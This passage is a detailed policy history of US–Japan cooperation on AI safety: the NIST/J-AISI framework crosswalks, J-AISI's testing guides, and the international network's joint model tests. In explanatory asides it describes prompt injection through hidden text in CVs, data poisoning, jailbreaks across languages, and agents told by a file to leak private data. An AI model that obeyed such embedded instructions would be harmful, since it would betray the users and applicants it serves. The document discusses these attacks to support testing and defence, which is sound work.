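In its October 2024 slides, J-AISI said one benefit of the whole crosswalk project was that users could compare the American and Japanese positions on a particular point without reading through the documents. This is true for robustness but not for safety, where the table leaves out two things that the Japanese guidelines cover.

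J-AISI wrote on the same slide that the definitions were similar, but that someone still had to check how each text used the terms in context. The two institutes had started that work on 1 May, the day after J-AISI published the table.

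## The comparison of concepts, September 2024

The first crosswalk compared definitions, so it could not show whether companies following the two texts would do the same things. NIST and J-AISI worked on that question from May to August 2024 and published a second table in mid-September. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* is 15 pages long and covers 39 topics. The institutes wrote "No differences noted" for 33 of them and described a difference for the other six. The table is useful for finding the passages on a subject in both texts, but it is a poor guide to how similar the texts are. A company that relied on the 33 entries could miss real differences.

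### How the institutes built the table

The topics come from the AI RMF's companion Playbook, which NIST published in full on 30 March 2023. Each AI RMF subcategory describes an outcome, and the Playbook lists NIST's suggestions for reaching it. The suggestions are voluntary and do not form a checklist, as Digital Government Hub's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Playbook* (2024) explains. NIST also links the subcategories to topics such as privacy or human oversight, so readers can find everything on one subject.

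The institutes reused those links, putting the topics in one column and the linked subcategories in another. Japan then identified the sections of its AI Guidelines for Business that deal with each topic, and the institutes added a column of observations on how the two texts align or differ. The first crosswalk covered only the main text of the guidelines. This one also covers the appendices, which give practical advice.

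The table is arranged by topic, so it brings together passages that the two texts put under different headings. The row on human oversight, for example, includes both NIST's Map 3.5 and the advice on human judgement that the Japanese text puts under fairness.

The comparison includes each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories in at least one row, but its coverage of the Japanese side is incomplete because a subject has a row only if NIST had a topic for it. The institutes cite neither fair competition nor innovation from the main text, although they had listed both in the first crosswalk. The count of 33 out of 39 therefore leaves out some distinctively Japanese content.

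The rows also differ greatly in size. The governance row covers all 19 subcategories of the Govern function. The institutes compare these with all of Part 2.E and Appendix 2 of the guidelines, among other sections, and sum them up in three words. Japan cites 39 sections and provisions for privacy but only one for risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company will accept.

### The six recorded differences

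An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system go wrong by giving it specially designed input. For example, a job applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the hiring tool to recommend them. The institutes found that both texts treat such attacks as a risk, but that NIST also recommends red-teaming. However, Japan cited only two provisions here, from the appendices for providers and business users. The guidelines cover red-teaming in Part 2.D, on advanced AI, which the institutes cite in other rows but not in this one. The difference may therefore hold for an ordinary hiring tool, but it does not hold for the virus chatbot.

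Both texts call for companies to monitor a system after its release, but the Japanese guidelines, unlike the American framework, also suggest incentives for people who report problems. A developer might pay an outsider who finds a way around a chatbot's refusals. The relevant Japanese sections are again in Part 2.D, so this idea comes partly from the White House commitments, by way of the G7.

Decommissioning, or taking a system out of use, is the clearest of the six. NIST wants companies to have mechanisms for shutting a system down safely and people responsible for doing it. The Japanese guidelines focus on giving stakeholders the necessary information after the company stops using the system. A company could do either properly without doing the other.

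The two texts differ on the diversity of the people who manage AI risks. The institutes wrote that both value a diverse group, and that NIST also wants expertise from several disciplines. For example, a company might put an employment lawyer and a psychologist on the team for its hiring tool, as well as engineers. The White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity. If NIST does so, the American half of this row could become outdated before the others.

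Drift is a gradual change in how well a system works, often because the world no longer resembles its training data. For example, the hiring tool might agree with experienced recruiters on 80 of every 100 applications in January but only 65 by December, because applicants have started to write their applications with chatbots. Both texts mention this risk, and the institutes wrote that NIST also emphasises regular monitoring to detect drift and respond to it. But they found no difference in the separate row on continuous monitoring, where they cite one of the same American subcategories, Measure 2.4. Apparently the Japanese guidelines advise companies to monitor their systems but do not connect this advice closely with drift.

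The longest entry is about pre-trained models, which one organisation has trained and others adapt. NIST wants companies to monitor them because of concerns including privacy, bias, security, unexpected effects and scientific validity. It also wants companies to document their controls on technology from outside suppliers. The Japanese guidelines give more detail on security, including how to detect, prevent and remove poisoning. An attacker poisons a model by tampering with its training data, for example by adding forged applications so that the model favours graduates of one college.

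For nine of the 39 topics, Japan cited only appendices. Four of the six differences are among those nine: adversarial attacks, decommissioning, drift and pre-trained models. The other two are among the 30 topics for which Japan cited the main text. This suggests that the two countries' texts agree more on general aims than on practice, though with so few differences it could be a coincidence. The institutes may also have compared the general passages less strictly, since broad statements about fairness or safety are easy to reconcile.

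### J-AISI's other list

In slides from October 2024, J-AISI listed eight differences instead of six. Five topics are on both lists, but J-AISI left out deployment and added continual improvement, continuous monitoring and risk culture.

| Topic | Published crosswalk | J-AISI's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | AI RMF adds red-teaming | Same |
| Decommissioning | AI RMF: safe shutdown; guidelines: information for stakeholders | Same |
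| Drift | AI RMF adds regular monitoring | Same |
| Diversity | Both: diversity of the people managing risks; AI RMF adds several disciplines | AI RMF: diversity and disciplines in managing risks; guidelines: diversity of the people who benefit from AI |
| Pre-trained models | AI RMF: monitoring and supplier controls; guidelines: security measures | AI RMF: monitoring; guidelines: ways of attacking the models |
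| Deployment | Guidelines add incentives for reporting problems | Not listed |
| Continual improvement | No differences noted | Guidelines also cover improving the management system |
| Continuous monitoring | No differences noted | Guidelines also cover monitoring the management system |
| Risk culture | No differences noted | AI RMF: organisational practices; guidelines: building a culture of AI governance |

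The evidence suggests that the two institutes did not publish separate versions of the table. DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI RMF and AI Guidelines for Business*, a summary of the table that J-AISI released, includes the difference on deployment but none of the three extra ones. The summary also mistakenly puts the text on diversity under decommissioning. *241205AI safety initiative in Japan*, by J-AISI's deputy director, Hiramoto (2024), links to a single version, numbered 1.0 and released on 18 September. The eight differences probably come from an earlier draft or from J-AISI's own analysis. J-AISI repeated them in March 2025, so it either had not noticed the mismatch or did not think it mattered.

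The published table rightly omits at least one of the three extra differences. A management system here is the set of rules, roles and reviews with which a company controls its AI. A company monitors the AI system when it checks the hiring tool's scores every month, and the management system when it checks whether anyone reads the monthly report. J-AISI's slides describe the AI RMF as focusing on monitoring the AI system. But under Govern 1.5, which is in the row on continuous monitoring, a company plans the monitoring and review of "the risk management process and its outcomes", as an excerpt in another crosswalk listed by NIST shows. This is very close to monitoring the management system. American officials may have pointed this out before publication, though neither institute has said so.

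On diversity, J-AISI's slides seem more accurate than the published table. A company that read the table would think about who is on its risk team. After reading the slides, it would also ask whether the hiring tool works for applicants who are blind or who write in a second language. The slides fit Japan's main references in this row better, because those references include the human-centric and fairness principles, which are largely about the people AI affects.

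### What "No differences noted" means

NIST explains in a footnote on the first page that the phrase means the institutes identified no major conceptual differences, and that it "does not imply that no differences are present". A company could easily overlook the footnote and treat the 33 entries as a finding that the texts are equivalent.

The phrase can be accurate but misleading, as the example of privacy shows. The first crosswalk has no Japanese definition of privacy, but in the second the institutes found no difference. Both can be true because in the second crosswalk the institutes compared the texts' advice to companies about privacy, not their definitions of it, and saw no major conflict.

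The missing definition can still matter. NIST's definition of privacy includes people's autonomy and dignity. Suppose the hiring tool guesses from a gap in a CV that an applicant has been seriously ill. The company's American staff would have good reason to treat this as a privacy problem, even if the company had obtained every document lawfully. The staff in Osaka would ask whether the guess complies with data-protection law and whether applicants could legitimately expect the company not to make it. They would probably reach the same conclusion, but the table doesn't indicate that they might not.

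The institutes' findings on resilience are harder to explain. In the first crosswalk, they noted that the Japanese guidelines do not clearly mention resilience, but five months later they found no difference on the topic "Secure and Resilient". They may have changed their minds because of material in the appendices, but they did not record this. The earlier note is the better guide for a company planning for a breakdown of its hiring tool.

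The second crosswalk puts accountability and transparency in the same row, although the Japanese ministries deliberately separated them. The institutes noted no difference here, so nothing in the crosswalk keeps a company from confusing the two.

Some of the references also look wrong. For "Secure and Resilient", the institutes cite only Part 2.C.8 of the main Japanese text, which is the eighth common principle, education and literacy. Security is the fifth, Part 2.C.5, and they cite it only once, in the row on risky emergent behaviour (harmful behaviour that nobody designed into the system). The row on staff training, where education and literacy would belong, has no reference to the main text. Readers looking for security guidance could still find it through the appendices, because the "Secure and Resilient" row also includes provisions for developers and providers under the fifth principle.

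The row on validity and reliability has a similar problem. It includes item VII of Part 2.D, which corresponds to the G7 principle on marking AI-generated content. A watermark can show that AI made a picture, but not that the system works as intended. These are probably clerical errors and affect only a few of several hundred references, but they matter because the references are the most useful part of the table.

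NIST's rules for its list of crosswalks help to explain how such errors could get through. Anyone can submit a crosswalk by email. NIST staff check that it maps the AI RMF to a resource that is free online, represents the AI RMF accurately and contains no advertising. These requirements do not cover the accuracy of references to the other text. NIST itself worked on the Japanese crosswalk, but Japan chose the Japanese sections, and J-AISI is the listed provider. The list also includes tables from Microsoft and BSA, a software industry group, and NIST's notice that listing is not endorsement applies to every entry.

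### Using the table

Suppose the company with the hiring tool decides to retire it. The American staff follow the AI RMF, so they have put someone in charge of the shutdown, removed the recruiters' access and checked that no other software still uses the tool's scores. The Osaka office wants to know whether this is enough in Japan. It would use the table as follows:

1. Find the row "Decommission". The American subcategories there are Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, which the staff in the United States have already worked through.
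2. Read the observation, which shows that the Japanese guidelines focus on informing stakeholders.
3. Look up the references, Appendix 5.A.U-7.i and U-7.ii. Appendix 5 is for business users, and the 7 stands for the seventh principle, accountability.
4. Add what is missing. The office might tell applicants when the company stopped using the tool and whom they can ask about past decisions.

The office does not have to repeat the shutdown work, and it might find the one extra task in an hour instead of a day. This is a modest form of interoperability. A Japanese company moving in the other direction would have more to do. It might have informed every applicant but left the tool running on a forgotten server that holds their personal data.

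Even this row is incomplete, because our company built the tool as well as using it, and the institutes cite nothing from Appendix 3, which is for developers. The staff would have to search that appendix themselves for anything on retiring a system.

For drift, the table mainly saves work. If the American staff compare the tool's recommendations with the recruiters' every month, they have already done the one thing that the institutes found NIST emphasises more, and the Osaka office can reuse the monthly figures. All three Japanese references are to provisions for developers, under safety, transparency and accountability. The transparency and accountability provisions suggest that the developer should also consider what to record about drift and what to tell the tool's users, but the office would have to look them up to learn this.

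The last column is empty for the 33 topics without a recorded difference, so the company has to compare the passages itself. J-AISI's claim that users can compare the two countries' positions without reading the documents is therefore true for at most six topics.

### The Japanese translation

J-AISI also translated the AI RMF into Japanese and published the translation on 4 July 2024, while the institutes were working on the second crosswalk. According to its status report, J-AISI checked the text with the US government, including the Departments of Commerce and State, to reach a "fixed interpretation" shared by both countries. NIST issued the translation in its own publication series in August. The evidence of American approval is therefore stronger for the translation than for the crosswalk.

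The translation raised some of the same vocabulary problems as the crosswalk. The usual Japanese word for reliability, *shinraisei*, can also mean trustworthiness. NIST treats reliability as only one part of trustworthiness, so using the same word for both would have confused readers. NIST's *AI リスクマネジメントフレームワーク（AI RMF 1.0）* (2023) mostly uses a phonetic spelling, *torasutowājinesu*, for "trustworthiness" and keeps *shinraisei* for reliability. It also spells "accountability" phonetically, as the Japanese ministries had done in their guidelines. These spellings avoid a misleading Japanese equivalent, but readers who don't know the English words have to rely on the definitions.

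J-AISI also translated the Playbook. *NIST AI リスクマネジメントフレームワークプレイブック* (2024) states at the front that the translation is meant to help people understand the Playbook and that they should consult the original for accuracy. With both translations and the crosswalk, a Japanese company can look up a topic, read the American subcategory in Japanese, find NIST's suggested actions and compare them with its own guidelines. For a small firm without English-speaking staff, the translations are probably more useful than the crosswalk, which is in English.

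### Claimed benefits and evidence of use

J-AISI said in its October slides that the crosswalks would support interoperability, help people understand each text by showing how it differs from the other, and be useful when either country revised its text. It also quoted a member of NIST's crosswalk staff, who found the cases where the texts differ in emphasis compelling and very useful for organisations to see. This view is sensible, because a company learns more from the entry on decommissioning than from 33 entries without detail, but the emphasis differs in only six cases.

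In its status report, J-AISI made the stronger claim that the crosswalk had enabled it "to confirm the interoperability between Japan and the U.S." on AI risk management. The table does not support this, because comparing the texts shows only that a company could plausibly reuse its records for one framework under the other, not how often this works. To confirm interoperability, the institutes could have checked how much of the Japanese guidelines one company's records for the AI RMF satisfied.

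J-AISI also said that it had compared concepts before other countries. Singapore's crosswalk came earlier but has no observations, so the claim is fair only on a narrow reading.

The second crosswalk makes J-AISI's plan to reach other countries' frameworks through the AI RMF more workable than the first did. It includes the numbers of AI RMF subcategories, so a Japanese company can go from the Japanese guidelines on decommissioning to Govern 1.7, and from there to the Singapore items listed under Govern 1. But Govern 1 has seven subcategories, on subjects from legal requirements to monitoring, so most of those items may have nothing to do with decommissioning.

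J-AISI is the only documented user of the crosswalk, and says it built on the results when it wrote its two guides to testing AI systems. No company appears to have said publicly that it used the crosswalk, but some may have, since companies rarely publish their internal compliance work. There is slightly more evidence that people use the translation. Arahira (2026), a Japanese cloud consultant, wrote in *I tried to understand NIST AI RMF (AI Risk Management Framework)* that the term "AI RMF" had started to come up occasionally in discussions of generative AI, and sent readers to J-AISI's translation. If a consultant was still introducing the American framework to Japanese readers in June 2026, demand for a detailed comparison with it was probably small.

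### Revisions since September 2024

NIST's list had no updated version of the table in June 2026, and neither institute appears to have published one by December. The American half of the table was still current in August 2026, because NIST had not replaced AI RMF 1.0. MIC (2026) also cites the January 2023 text of AI RMF 1.0 in a reference list issued on the same day as version 1.2 of the Japanese guidelines.

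NIST has promised a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028. The version number will show users of the crosswalk how large a revision is, because a minor one would be 1.1 and a major one 2.0. Most of the subcategory numbers would probably still work after a minor revision, but after a major one someone would need to check them before a company relied on them. NIST also planned to update the Playbook often and to review comments on it every six months, so the links between topics and subcategories could change even if the framework does not.

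The Japanese half is the weaker one because of the three updates to the guidelines. J-AISI had expected the table to be useful for such updates, and the ministries could have used the six differences as a list of possible additions, for example by linking drift to regular monitoring. No public document shows whether they did, so some of the recorded differences may no longer exist in version 1.2.

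The table also omits the framework's companion on generative AI, which Biden had ordered and NIST published on 26 July 2024, shortly before the institutes finished their work. The companion is at least as relevant to a chatbot developer as the general framework. Singapore produced a crosswalk to it in May 2025. NIST's list has no equivalent from Japan, although Japanese ministries revised the guidelines partly to keep up with generative AI.

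J-AISI seems to have moved on to other work. The crosswalk had its own heading among the main events in the status report for 2024. In J-AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the four main headings on the year's activities are evaluation methods and guides, regulation and standards, international cooperation, and work with industry and society.

Some of its staff are still interested in the method, however. In *Automated Crosswalk Toward Greater Interoperability in AI Safety*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and colleagues argue that documents on AI safety are hard to compare objectively because so many are unstructured. An automated comparison would suit texts that change every year because the institutes could rerun it after each update. Someone would still have to check the references, or the comparison could again place security beside education and literacy.

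## Shared testing and the international network, May to November 2024

In April 2024 the American and Japanese governments had committed only to "future collaboration" on interoperable methods and evaluations for AI safety. Over the following months, the two institutes shared testing work mainly through an international network that the United States launched and chaired. Japan played little part in the network's first test but a large part in its second, by which time the Americans were doing less. The two institutes do not appear to have ever tested a model as a pair.

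### The Seoul statement

Six weeks after Kishida's visit to Washington, Japan, the United States, eight other countries and the EU agreed on a text that covers much of the same ground. Their leaders backed it on 21 May at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they express an intent to promote "complementarity and interoperability in our technical methodologies and overall approaches". They also list steps that this "may include":

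- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations, data sets and criteria, or creating them together
- strengthening each other's capacity for research, testing and guidance
- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting good security practices in research

This is more specific than the April fact sheet. If the American institute found that a chatbot gave beginners some help with a dangerous virus, it could share the finding with J-AISI, or pass on the questions so J-AISI could ask them in Japanese. But the leaders qualified the most sensitive items with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and set no dates.

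The leaders also announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They attached the statement to a broader declaration in which they supported putting the Hiroshima code of conduct into practice, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Seoul summit therefore brought together the two things Kishida's government cared about most, the G7 code and the new institutes.

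For J-AISI, a network was easier to staff than a series of bilateral agreements. An institute with about 30 staff can send two people to one working group much more easily than it can run nine separate partnerships. But members of a network can share through it only what they are willing to show every other member. The United States might trust Japan with a set of questions about viruses and still not want to send it to the rest of the network.

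J-AISI went to a forum held alongside the summit and had bilateral meetings there about future cooperation. In its status report, J-AISI does not record whom it met or what came of the meetings.

### J-AISI's guides to testing

In September 2024, the same month the second crosswalk came out, J-AISI published two guides for people who develop or provide AI systems. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* covers what to evaluate, and the *Red Teaming Methodology Guide on AI Safety* covers one method of evaluation. J-AISI issued both in English as well as Japanese so that institutes abroad could use them.

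J-AISI based the evaluation guide on the AI Guidelines for Business, and its definition of AI safety follows the first six of the guidelines' ten principles. The guide also covers data quality. An evaluator applying these ideas to the hiring tool would check whether it recommends women less often than similarly qualified men, whether it reveals applicants' personal data, and whether the old application forms were good enough to train a model on.

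A company uses the red-teaming guide to test whether its existing measures against a risk withstand an attack. Suppose the company has told its hiring tool to ignore instructions inside a CV. A red team would write CVs with instructions hidden in white text, small print or another language, and see whether any of them changed the tool's recommendation. If one did, the company would have to improve the measure and attack it again.

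It is harder to tell what the Japanese institute took from American work in writing the guides. J-AISI says it based both guides on the crosswalk. This seems plausible for the red-teaming guide, which covers AI systems in general and fills the gap on adversarial attacks that the two institutes had recorded in the second crosswalk. But J-AISI had already listed red-teaming as a priority on 25 April, before work on the second crosswalk began, so it would probably have written the guide anyway.

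The guides are also J-AISI's own documents, not shared methods of the kind the governments had discussed in April. J-AISI does not describe the US AISI as a co-author or say that the US institute adopted either guide. In early 2025 J-AISI planned to make the evaluation items more detailed by using both guides, which suggests that it had little experience with them when it published them. It also planned to study how far software could automate the evaluations, since few companies can afford a team of specialists.

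### The San Francisco meeting

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the Seoul statement but were not members. Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had announced in September that Kenya would be the final member at that stage, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

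The US AISI became the network's first chair. In a joint mission statement, the members described the network as a forum for technical expertise that would support "interoperable principles and best practices". They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. They did not say that any institute would accept another's results.

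The meeting's three tracks covered AI-generated content, testing foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. In the risk assessment track, the members agreed that an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Reproducible" would mean that another team could repeat a developer's assessment and get much the same answer. The members left open how to put these criteria into practice. J-AISI planned to work with the other institutes on turning them into specific actions and evaluation methods.

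Japan's clearest role was in the session on evaluating models in several languages, which it co-chaired with Singapore. The subject suited J-AISI because Japanese users needed someone to check that a model's safeguards worked in Japanese, and the leading American developers had less reason to do so. The work also required fluent speakers more than secret information, and J-AISI could provide such speakers without a laboratory.

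At the same meeting, the United States announced a separate arrangement for its most sensitive tests. The US AISI would lead a national security taskforce to test models for risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security and hacking. Its experts would come from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others. The taskforce had no foreign members, so an American test of the virus chatbot would have suited it better than the network.

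### The first joint test

The network ran its first test in October and November 2024 to have something to discuss in San Francisco. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, which its developer, Meta, had released openly, so the testers did not need special access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a pilot, meant to find out what goes wrong when several governments try to run the same test. The testers used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers:

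- GSM8K, mathematical word problems at primary-school level
- SQuAD2.0, questions about short passages, some of which the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something
- MMMLU, a test of the model's abilities in fourteen languages

The network acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish good models from each other. For a pilot, this hardly mattered.

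The American, British and Singaporean institutes did the testing and met weekly. On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's score was 89.9% and the United States' was 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the settings for how long the model's reasoning could be and how the software picked the final answer out of the text. For example, if the software cuts the model off before it states its answer, the software may mark correct reasoning as wrong. After the teams fixed these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

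| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answers correct | 89.9%, then 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The F1 score in the second row combines precision and recall, so a model loses points both for adding wrong material and for leaving out right material. The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British and Singaporean testers gave it basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions for this benchmark. On the same questions, the same model scored more than nine points higher in the American test than in the British one.

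This result is the most useful one for judging what the two governments had promised in April. If J-AISI had received the American figure of 82.7 without the instructions used to produce it, and then got 73 in its own test of a rival model, it could easily have concluded that the rival was worse. Interoperable evaluations therefore require testers to agree on details that no summit document mentions, such as the length limit on an answer. The network suggested that testers record their methods before they start and agree on how to report negative results.

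The US AISI ran the third benchmark alone. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given it worked examples in English whatever the language of the question, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. After a virtual discussion, the members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

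Japan's part in this work was small. The network names the three institutes that did the testing and says they had "input from other Network Members", but it doesn't name Japan or describe the input. The broader network then discussed the preliminary findings, so J-AISI could have commented on the plan or the results, but nothing indicates that it ran the model.

Japan was more active in another exercise that November, the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which tested how models behave across languages and cultures. J-AISI counts Japan as a major participant. Japan's National Institute of Informatics, two universities and a deep-learning association evaluated language models at the event. This gave Japan some practical experience of testing with a foreign government before it took on a larger role in the network.

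### The second and third tests

Japan took on a leading role in the second joint test, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Japan and Singapore as leaders of the multilingual part and Britain as leader of a part on hacking. The full report on the multilingual part, Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), describes Singapore as the leader. The later description is probably more accurate, because Singapore designed the method with the other members and ran the tests in all ten languages.

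Japan still did several things it had not done in the pilot. It ran the Japanese tests independently to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results, and its reviewers judged the Japanese answers by hand. The National Institute of Informatics, one of J-AISI's affiliated bodies, had written one of the three sets of prompts. For the part on hacking, Japan translated test material into Japanese and compared the model's performance in Japanese and English.

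For the multilingual test, the institutes translated 699 English prompts into up to nine other languages and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes then used a third model to judge whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked its judgements.

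On average, reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair must be in and recommended getting legal advice. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

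These numbers are rough because the institutes reported a single run for each language, and most languages had only a few reviewers. Both models are also long out of date. But a developer that relied on an automated judge to check its Japanese safeguards would have had good reason to check them again, and testing only in English could not have revealed this.

The United States did not take part in the multilingual part, though the network credits it with input and analysis on hacking. It took no part in the third test, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the other nine members, including Japan, as participants. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking.

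The fraud and leaks strand tested two models as agents on 158 tasks in English and eight other languages, and used two models as judges. The tools only simulated their effects, so an agent that tried to send someone's money away did no harm. In some tasks the user asked for something innocent, such as reading a file, and the file contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. An agent failed if it either obeyed that instruction or refused the user's request. Japan's contribution included an analysis of the Japanese results.

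The US institute led the first test, advised on part of the second, and did not take part in the third. Neither it nor the network seems to have given a reason. The Trump administration took office between the first and second tests, and its different priorities are the most likely explanation.

### Common guidance on evaluation

The US institute stayed in the network, however, and greatly influenced its written guidance. In December 2025 it hosted the members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. The following February they published a list of practices they broadly agreed on, along with open questions. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), many of these reflected the US institute's work, including its draft guidance on benchmark tests.

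The network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, completed its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide builds on the American guidance and is mainly for third-party evaluators, who test models other organisations have developed. The guide covers choosing a benchmark that fits the test's purpose, making results comparable, getting a model to perform as well as it can, and keeping proper logs. The pilot teams had run into nearly all of these problems in 2024.

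This guide comes closest, of everything that followed the April summit, to the shared methods that the two governments had in mind. Both countries belong to the network that issued it, and evaluators in Tokyo and Washington could use it to avoid the nine-point gap on SQuAD2.0. But it took more than two years, ten members produced it, and nobody has to follow it. It covers how to measure a model, not whether to release it, so it does not settle how much help with a virus is too much.

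### No American–Japanese test

The American and British institutes did test models as a pair. In late 2024 they examined two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, looking at skills such as biology, hacking and software development. They kept working together after the change of government in Washington. UK AISI's list of publications includes a joint assessment, apparently from around July 2026, of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

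The US AISI seems to have run no equivalent test with J-AISI alone. J-AISI's status report for 2024 lists none, and no later test has come to light. The two governments reviewed their cooperation on technology in October 2026, when Kratsios met Japan's science minister in Kyoto. According to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026), they promised more dialogue on AI and work towards best practices for industry standards. The article's account of their joint statement mentions neither institute. The institutes may have run a test privately, but a government that had promised collaboration at a summit would have had good reason to announce it.

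The absence is easy to understand for unreleased models. J-AISI had few testers and no access of its own to the models in 2024, and American officials had doubts about information security in Japan.

These reasons do not explain why the two institutes never tested a public model together. The pilot took three teams about two months, and everything they needed was public. By early 2025, J-AISI had run a model itself for the multilingual test. A joint test of the virus chatbot could have been modest, with the Americans writing questions, the Japanese translating them, and both teams comparing the answers.

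Perhaps a separate test seemed unnecessary because the network let J-AISI work on the subject it cared about most, with partners who were keen on it. By the time J-AISI had some experience, the US institute was also withdrawing from joint tests. Whatever the reason, the lack of a separate test probably hurt Japan more than the US. Most of the leading models are American, their safeguards may be weaker in Japanese, and the institute closest to their developers did not take part in the tests of this.

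### The pledge on AI-generated content

In April the two governments had also promised research and standards on AI-generated content, and said they would authenticate and label their own official material. The research part made some progress in San Francisco, where the network published a joint research agenda. It covers the security and robustness of existing methods for marking AI-generated content, new marking methods, and ways to stop models from producing harmful material such as sexual images of children.

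Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million in response:

| Funder | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | Safe AI in partner countries, including research on AI-generated content |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting and preventing the risks |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship that fits the agenda |
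| Australia | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards in AI models and systems |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | Support for the agenda |

The total includes only the first year of Korean and Australian funding. It also includes the whole American contribution, although USAID meant to spend that money on safe AI more generally, in countries that received American aid. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so it is unclear how much of its money reached researchers. NIST announced no commitment from Japan, though Japan may have funded such research under other programmes.

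The US AISI released the final version of its own report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, at the meeting. It sets out voluntary measures against fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. The report partly fulfils the April pledge, which let each government do much of the work alone. It is harder to establish when Japan worked on detection. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the Japanese government's draft revision of its national AI plan, released in June 2026, included support for technology to detect AI-generated content. At least some of that support was therefore still only planned more than two years after the summit.

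It is unclear whether either government labelled its official material. Neither NIST's San Francisco announcement nor J-AISI's status report mentions it. The institutes would not necessarily have been responsible, since a ministry's press office could attach digital signatures to its own releases. But a government that had kept this pledge could have shown it unusually easily, by pointing to a signed press release, and the institutes' accounts of their work on AI-generated content include no such example.

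### Where the institutes and the network stand

As of December 2026, all three bodies still exist, but only J-AISI has kept its original name. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government. It has the same ten members and plans further guidance, especially on agents. The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it received a new mandate to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November. CAISSI has $10 million a year,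 about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that its director resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. It has had no permanent head since. J-AISI, still part of IPA, has found a more active partner in South Korea's institute. On 8 and 9 October the two held their first joint technical workshop, where about 30 researchers and engineers discussed policy, model evaluation and red-teaming.
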